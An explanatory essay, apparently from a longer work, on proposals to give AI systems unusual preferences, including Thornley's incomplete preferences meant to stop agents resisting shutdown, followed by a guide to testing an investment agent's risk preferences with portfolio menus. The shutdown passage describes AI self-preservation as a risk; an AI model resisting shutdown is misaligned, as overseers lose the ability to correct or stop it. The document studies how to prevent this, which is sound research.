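Some researchers want to give AI systems unusual preferences on purpose. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training language models with utility functions in which each extra unit is worth less, or in which too much is worse than enough. If a model adds up its points for two goals, 20 for one and 0 for the other is as good as 10 for each. If it adds up the square roots instead, the uneven result is worth 4.5 and the even one 6.3, so the model does better by pursuing both goals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose expect this training to discourage models from pursuing one goal without limit, but they haven't tested it.

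The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown. His agent would prefer to do more of its task in a given running time, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Suppose it could finish 10 jobs before an early shutdown or 15 before a late one. It might choose either, and raising the 10 to 12 wouldn't make it prefer the early shutdown. The idea is that such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. Thornley and his co-authors have trained simple agents in small grid worlds towards this pattern. They reduced an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing the same running time, so the best strategy was to vary the running time while doing as much as possible within each.

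Making one option slightly better, such as by offering 12 jobs instead of 10, would help to show whether a language model is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them, like the charity's board that couldn't rank a reading programme against a clinic.

Any tendency towards conventional preferences would be a problem for both proposals. If a model tends to treat more as better, or has learned from human writing that staying alive is better than dying, it might gradually lose an unusual preference it was given for safety. Whoever trained the model would need to check that the preference persisted in long tasks as well as short tests.

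### A check before delegating

The teacher can test an agent before giving it any money. She should start by running her intended prompt without the part about risk, to find the agent's default under that exact wording. Then she can write menus on which her preference and the default disagree. Buchanan and Foster recommend their published code as a protocol for testing agents, and their menus of returns and standard deviations would suit her case. If the agent turned out to be cautious by default, she could use menus such as these:

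| Portfolio A (return, standard deviation) | Portfolio B (return, standard deviation) | Teacher | Cautious default | Risk-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, 10 | 7%, 25 | B | A | B |
| 4%, 5 | 4.5%, 20 | B | A | B |
| 6%, 10 | 5%, 40 | A | A | B |

An agent that ignores her instruction will choose A every time, and one that thinks she enjoys risk will choose B every time. Only an agent that chooses B, B and A has chosen as she would. She would learn very little from a choice between 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 and 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, because all three investors would take the 8 per cent.

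Three menus are too few to rule out luck. She should vary the numbers, present each menu in both orders and reword the question. If the agent fails, she can replace her description with a rule, such as "Always choose the option with the higher expected return, even if the return is only slightly higher and the option is much riskier", and retest it. She could also show it some of her own choices, try another model or make the decisions herself.

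An agent that passes the check may still fail on the job, because models' choices from simple menus didn't reliably predict how they played longer games. The teacher should include some of the menus in a long trial with pretend money, giving the agent the same tools and account records it will have later. In some trials, the record should show that a previous manager invested cautiously, to test whether the agent copies those choices. She should repeat the whole check whenever the provider replaces the model.
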